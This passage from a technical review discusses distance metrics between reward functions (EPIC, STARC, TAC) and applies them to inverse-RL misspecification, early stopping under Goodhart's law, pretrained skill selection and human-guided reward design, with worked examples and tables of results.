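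If a reward model scores each step of an answer instead of the whole, shaping can depend on the unfinished text, and centering by prompt no longer removes it. Estimating the value of each unfinished answer then requires sampled continuations or a value network, which takes much more computation.

Papers that apply EPIC or related distances to language reward models are hard to find. Researchers usually check which of two answers to the same prompt a reward model scores higher. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of bias against African American Language, evaluates 17 reward models this way, including some trained with DPO. Adding the same offset to both scores doesn't change which answer scores higher. With two answers per prompt, the centered distance depends on how closely the models' score differences match, while a count of which answers score higher uses only the signs of those differences.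 Two reward models could rank every pair the same way even though the gap between the scores is large in one model and small in the other, and policies trained on the two models could then behave differently.

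## Using the distances to evaluate and analyze reward learning

Inverse reinforcement learning has to assume something about how a demonstrator's reward leads to their behavior. A common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking the action and then acting optimally. Real people don't behave exactly like this, so the inferred reward may be wrong even with unlimited data. Skalse and Abate use a STARC metric to work out how wrong it can be.

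### A slightly wrong model of the demonstrator

Suppose an algorithm assumes that a reward R leads to the policy f(R), but the demonstrator's policy is g(R). The algorithm observes g(R) and returns some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). Leaving aside some technical conditions, Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to g if every such R′ is within a distance ε of R. They prove that f is ε-robust to g exactly when the demonstrator's policy is always the one f assigns to some reward within ε of the true reward.

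The theorem applies only if rewards that lead to the same policy under f are at distance zero. Boltzmann rationality meets this condition under a STARC metric, because rewards with the same Boltzmann policy differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution. It does not meet the condition under EPIC, because two rewards that differ only by S′-redistribution can have an EPIC distance of almost 1. The assumption that demonstrators act optimally does not meet the condition even under a STARC metric, because rewards with the same optimal policy can rank other policies differently.

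A wrong β is harmless because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. Doubling β has the same effect on behavior as doubling the reward. A wrong discount factor γ is much more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in γ, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, on a scale where rewards that rank policies in opposite orders are 1 apart. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect the next state.

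The two-state example shows how this happens. Suppose the demonstrator has reward A and a discount factor of 0.51, while the algorithm assumes 0.5. Under A, the better action in each state is worth 1 more than the other whatever γ is, so A fits the demonstrator's choices perfectly. A plus any potential shaping with γ = 0.5 fits them equally well. If the potential is 0 in state 0 and 200 in state 1, each arrival in state 1 earns a bonus of 100, and the next transition subtracts 200. With γ = 0.5 the two cancel, but with γ = 0.51 the discounted penalty is 102, so each arrival loses 2. Since A gives only 1 for an arrival, the shaped reward ranks all policies in the opposite order from A. The distance between the two rewards is 1, so by the triangle inequality at least one of them is 0.5 or more away from the true reward, whatever that is.

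The same argument works for the transition probabilities. Suppose switching out of state 0 fails 21% of the time and the algorithm assumes 20%. Adding 36 to the reward for a success and subtracting 144 from the reward for a failure changes the average reward for an attempt by 0.8 × 36 − 0.2 × 144 = 0 under the assumed rate, so it does not affect the fit. Under the real rate, it lowers the average by 1.8. The average immediate reward for an attempt is then −1.01 instead of 0.79, and the agent does better to stay in state 0.

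Both examples depend on extreme rewards. In the discounting example, the ranking of policies changes only if the potential exceeds 1 divided by the error in γ. If the algorithm considered only potentials between 0 and 10, the ranking would stay the same. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of rewards in a similar way, but this helps only if the set contains the true reward. The error also matters less for imitation. An agent trained on either reward with γ = 0.5 learns the demonstrator's best policy, so the error matters only when someone uses the reward with a different γ or reads it as a description of what the demonstrator wants.

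Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. A demonstrator with reward 0.01 × A and β = 1 picks the better action 50.25% of the time, and one with −0.01 × A picks it 49.75% of the time. Telling which side of 50% the demonstrator is on would take roughly 150,000 observed choices in a state. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward has this problem, even if all rewards must have the same size, because shaping can make up most of that size. A demonstrator this close to indifferent would lose little from a wrong inference, but STARC metrics divide out scale, so the measured error is as large as it would be for a demonstrator with strong preferences.

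All these results concern the worst case. Skalse and Abate's longer article, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cites 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the demonstrator led to large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved, so better models are still worth building. The theorems show that a good fit to the demonstrations doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one.

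### When to stop optimizing a proxy

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies agents trained on a proxy, an imperfect version of the true reward. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In training, this means the true return first rises with the proxy return and later falls.

They project the proxy and the true reward onto the directions in which policies' occupancy measures can differ, then measure the difference between the two rewards as the angle between their projections. This angle is a STARC metric. In the two-state example, let the true reward be C + 0.8A and the proxy C + 0.3A, so the proxy undervalues arriving in state 1. The angle between them is about 21°. Training starts from a random policy and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest.

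| Policy, starting from state 0 | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Act at random | 1.30 | 1.80 |
| Switch out of state 0 38% of the time, always stay in state 1 | 1.78 | 2.33 |
| Always stay | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Both returns rise at first. Once the agent always stays in state 1, it can raise the proxy return only by leaving state 0 less often, which lowers the true return. Geometrically, the policy has reached the edge of the set of possible policies, so further training has to change direction and follow the edge.

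The stopping rule uses an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. A movement at an angle φ to the proxy raises the proxy return at cos φ times the fastest possible rate. The angle between the movement and the true reward could be as large as φ + θ, so the movement is certain to raise the true return only if φ + θ is less than 90°, or equivalently if cos φ > sin θ. Training should therefore stop when the proxy return gained per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its maximum. (The published pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round.) In the example, sin θ is 0.35 and the rate along the edge is 0.16 times the maximum, so training stops at a true return of 2.33.

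However, the rule also stops training that would have helped. If the true reward were C, only 15° from the proxy, the agent would stop at a true return of 1.45, although further training would have raised it to 2.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. They generated pairs of rewards and moved from one to the other in steps to get proxies at different distances. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. The stopping rule prevented every one of these falls, but it also gave up a lot of true reward:

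| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a free path to the goal | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with random rewards | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

These figures are for one of two training methods, and the other gave similar results. Even among the runs where the true return fell, a straight line fitted to the results suggests that stopping early helps only if the fall exceeds about 21% of the range of returns. The rule therefore suits tasks where a late fall would be much worse than a mediocre result.

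The rule also needs a value for θ. If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too large, training stops sooner than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgments of the true reward, but estimation errors in large environments make this difficult. In Reacher, for example, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and its shaped copy corresponds to an angle of about 53° instead of 0°. With that value of θ, training would stop as soon as the rate fell below 80% of its maximum. The rule also requires occupancy measures, which take a lot of computation to estimate in large environments.

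### Choosing a pretrained skill

Some robots learn a range of skills before anyone gives them a task. Each skill has a code z, and a network called a discriminator learns to score how well a transition fits each code. The usual way to choose a skill for a task is to try several in the environment. In *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022) instead treat the discriminator's score as a reward function and pick the code whose reward has the smallest EPIC distance from the task's reward, without taking any steps in the environment.

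They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target or pushes a block, and on four tasks in a simulated kitchen. The table gives the reward that the chosen skill earned before any further training, averaged over three seeds. The EPIC column gives the results of a search that repeatedly samples 1,000 codes and concentrates on the best 100.

| Task | Smallest EPIC distance | Best of ten skills tried | Random skill |
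|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 95.9 | 85.0 | 16.7 |
| Push a block | 80.2 | 74.3 | 51.5 |
| Move a kettle | 105 | 105 | 18.7 |
| Open a sliding cabinet | 5.00 | 4.81 | 2.00 |
| Open a hinged cabinet | 175 | 175 | 7.0 |
| Flip a light switch | 182 | 190 | 53.7 |

The skills EPIC chose were far better than those chosen at random and about as good as those found by trial. However, a different set of ten trials, spaced evenly through the range of codes, scored 97.3 on the reaching task, beating EPIC. Using EPIC instead of trials also saves relatively little, since ten trials of the reaching task take 2,000 steps and Adeniji and colleagues set aside 100,000 for further training.

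A second experiment gives more direct evidence for EPIC. When the researchers replaced it with a distance between the raw rewards, the chosen skill's reward fell from 21.0 to 8.7 with L1 and 7.9 with L2. Learning a scale factor to match the two rewards lowered these results further, to 5.5 and 4.0. A scale factor can't remove shaping or constant shifts, and it lets the search shrink a poorly matching reward toward zero.

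Coverage mattered here too. The skills earned about 20 when the researchers compared rewards on states from the whole workspace, but only 3 to 6 when they used states whose components were all between 0 and 1. Very sparse task rewards also caused problems. On a unit square, a goal with a radius of 0.03 gave largely uninformative distances, while a radius of 0.07 worked much better. The smaller goal covers about 0.3% of the square, so only about three of 1,000 random states would fall inside it.

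### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

EPIC could choose skills because the task's reward was available. An engineer who is still designing a reward has nothing to compare it with except what people want. For this situation, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person compares pairs of runs, and the reward ranks the same pairs by their returns. If P pairs agree and Q disagree, the coefficient is

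(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where X counts the pairs tied only under the reward and Y those tied only for the person. This is Kendall's tau-b, a standard rank correlation, and it runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a driving reward gives a return of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A 90% chance of success with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks this gamble above staying parked. Most people would rank it lower. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

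Positive scaling and constant shifts never change the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for infinite runs, shaping never changes it if and only if the runs in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Otherwise shaping can reverse a ranking, as in the two-state example, where staying in state 1 gives a higher return than staying in state 0 under A but a lower one under B. The result is also weaker for runs that end early. In their tests, runs stopped after 200 steps with γ = 0.99, so the return still included about 13% of the final state's potential.

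A user study of TAC had 11 participants who work with reinforcement learning. For a small grid task where an agent has to find food and water, they chose between two rewards at a time, knowing how a domain expert had ranked 12 runs. They picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the TAC values, and 95% when they also had a plot of the rankings. On a seven-point scale, they reported a workload of 3.19 with only the rewards, 1.96 with the TAC values, and 1.83 with the values and the plot.

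The test was easier than real reward design. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, so it contained no human error. Also, in 11 of the 12 pairs, one reward produced policies that scored below 2, when the best possible score is about 96. The small number of runs was less of a problem. Coefficients from 12 runs had a rank correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200 runs, and coefficients from 25 runs had a correlation of 0.93.

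In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft, using a real person's preferences between video clips. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. The difference was statistically significant on a one-sided test, but the groups had only six and five people. One complete success and four complete failures would give the reported 20% average and its standard error of 20 points.

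Because participants still adjusted the weights more than 40 times on average, the researchers also turned the coefficient into a training objective, Soft-TAC. It replaces the count of agreeing pairs with a smooth function of the difference in returns. This function levels off, which limits how much a mislabeled pair can affect training. Reward models trained this way matched or beat those trained with the standard loss on three simulated control tasks, including the lander.

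TAC doesn't guarantee anything about regret. It depends only on the order of the runs that the person has seen, so a reward with a perfect score can still lead an agent to a very bad policy. Suppose someone whose true reward is A compares two runs from state 1, one that stays there and one that moves to state 0 and stays there. A gives them 2 and 0, and C gives them 2 and 1, so C gets a coefficient of 1. From state 0, however, the best policy for C is the worst for A. The EPIC distance between A and C, with full coverage, is 0.707. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking runs that show clearly different behavior, which makes such failures less likely but can't rule them out.

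### How widely researchers use the distances

According to Skalse and Abate, EPIC was the most widely used of these distances in early 2024, judging by citations. It also appears most often in experiments. For instance, Rocamonde and colleagues used it to evaluate image-based rewards. STARC metrics have mostly been used in theoretical work, often in papers by their inventors. Skalse, for example, is an author of both the misspecification results and the stopping rule. DARD and SRRD seem to have had little use outside the papers that introduced or compared them, though SRRD's inventors did use it to classify agents.

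Even EPIC is usually a supplementary measurement. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ranks six published methods by how well the trained policies score and reports EPIC distances only in an appendix. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* covers the distances, but this is weak evidence that practitioners compute them.

The need for a reference reward probably explains much of this. Someone with a good reference reward can often train on it directly, so the distances are most useful in benchmarks, where researchers hide the reference from the method they are testing. The reference can also be poor. On two tasks where a simulated humanoid should walk or crawl, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all of them unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped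 backward or rocked in place earned about as much. A learned reward at distance zero from that reference would have the same flaw.
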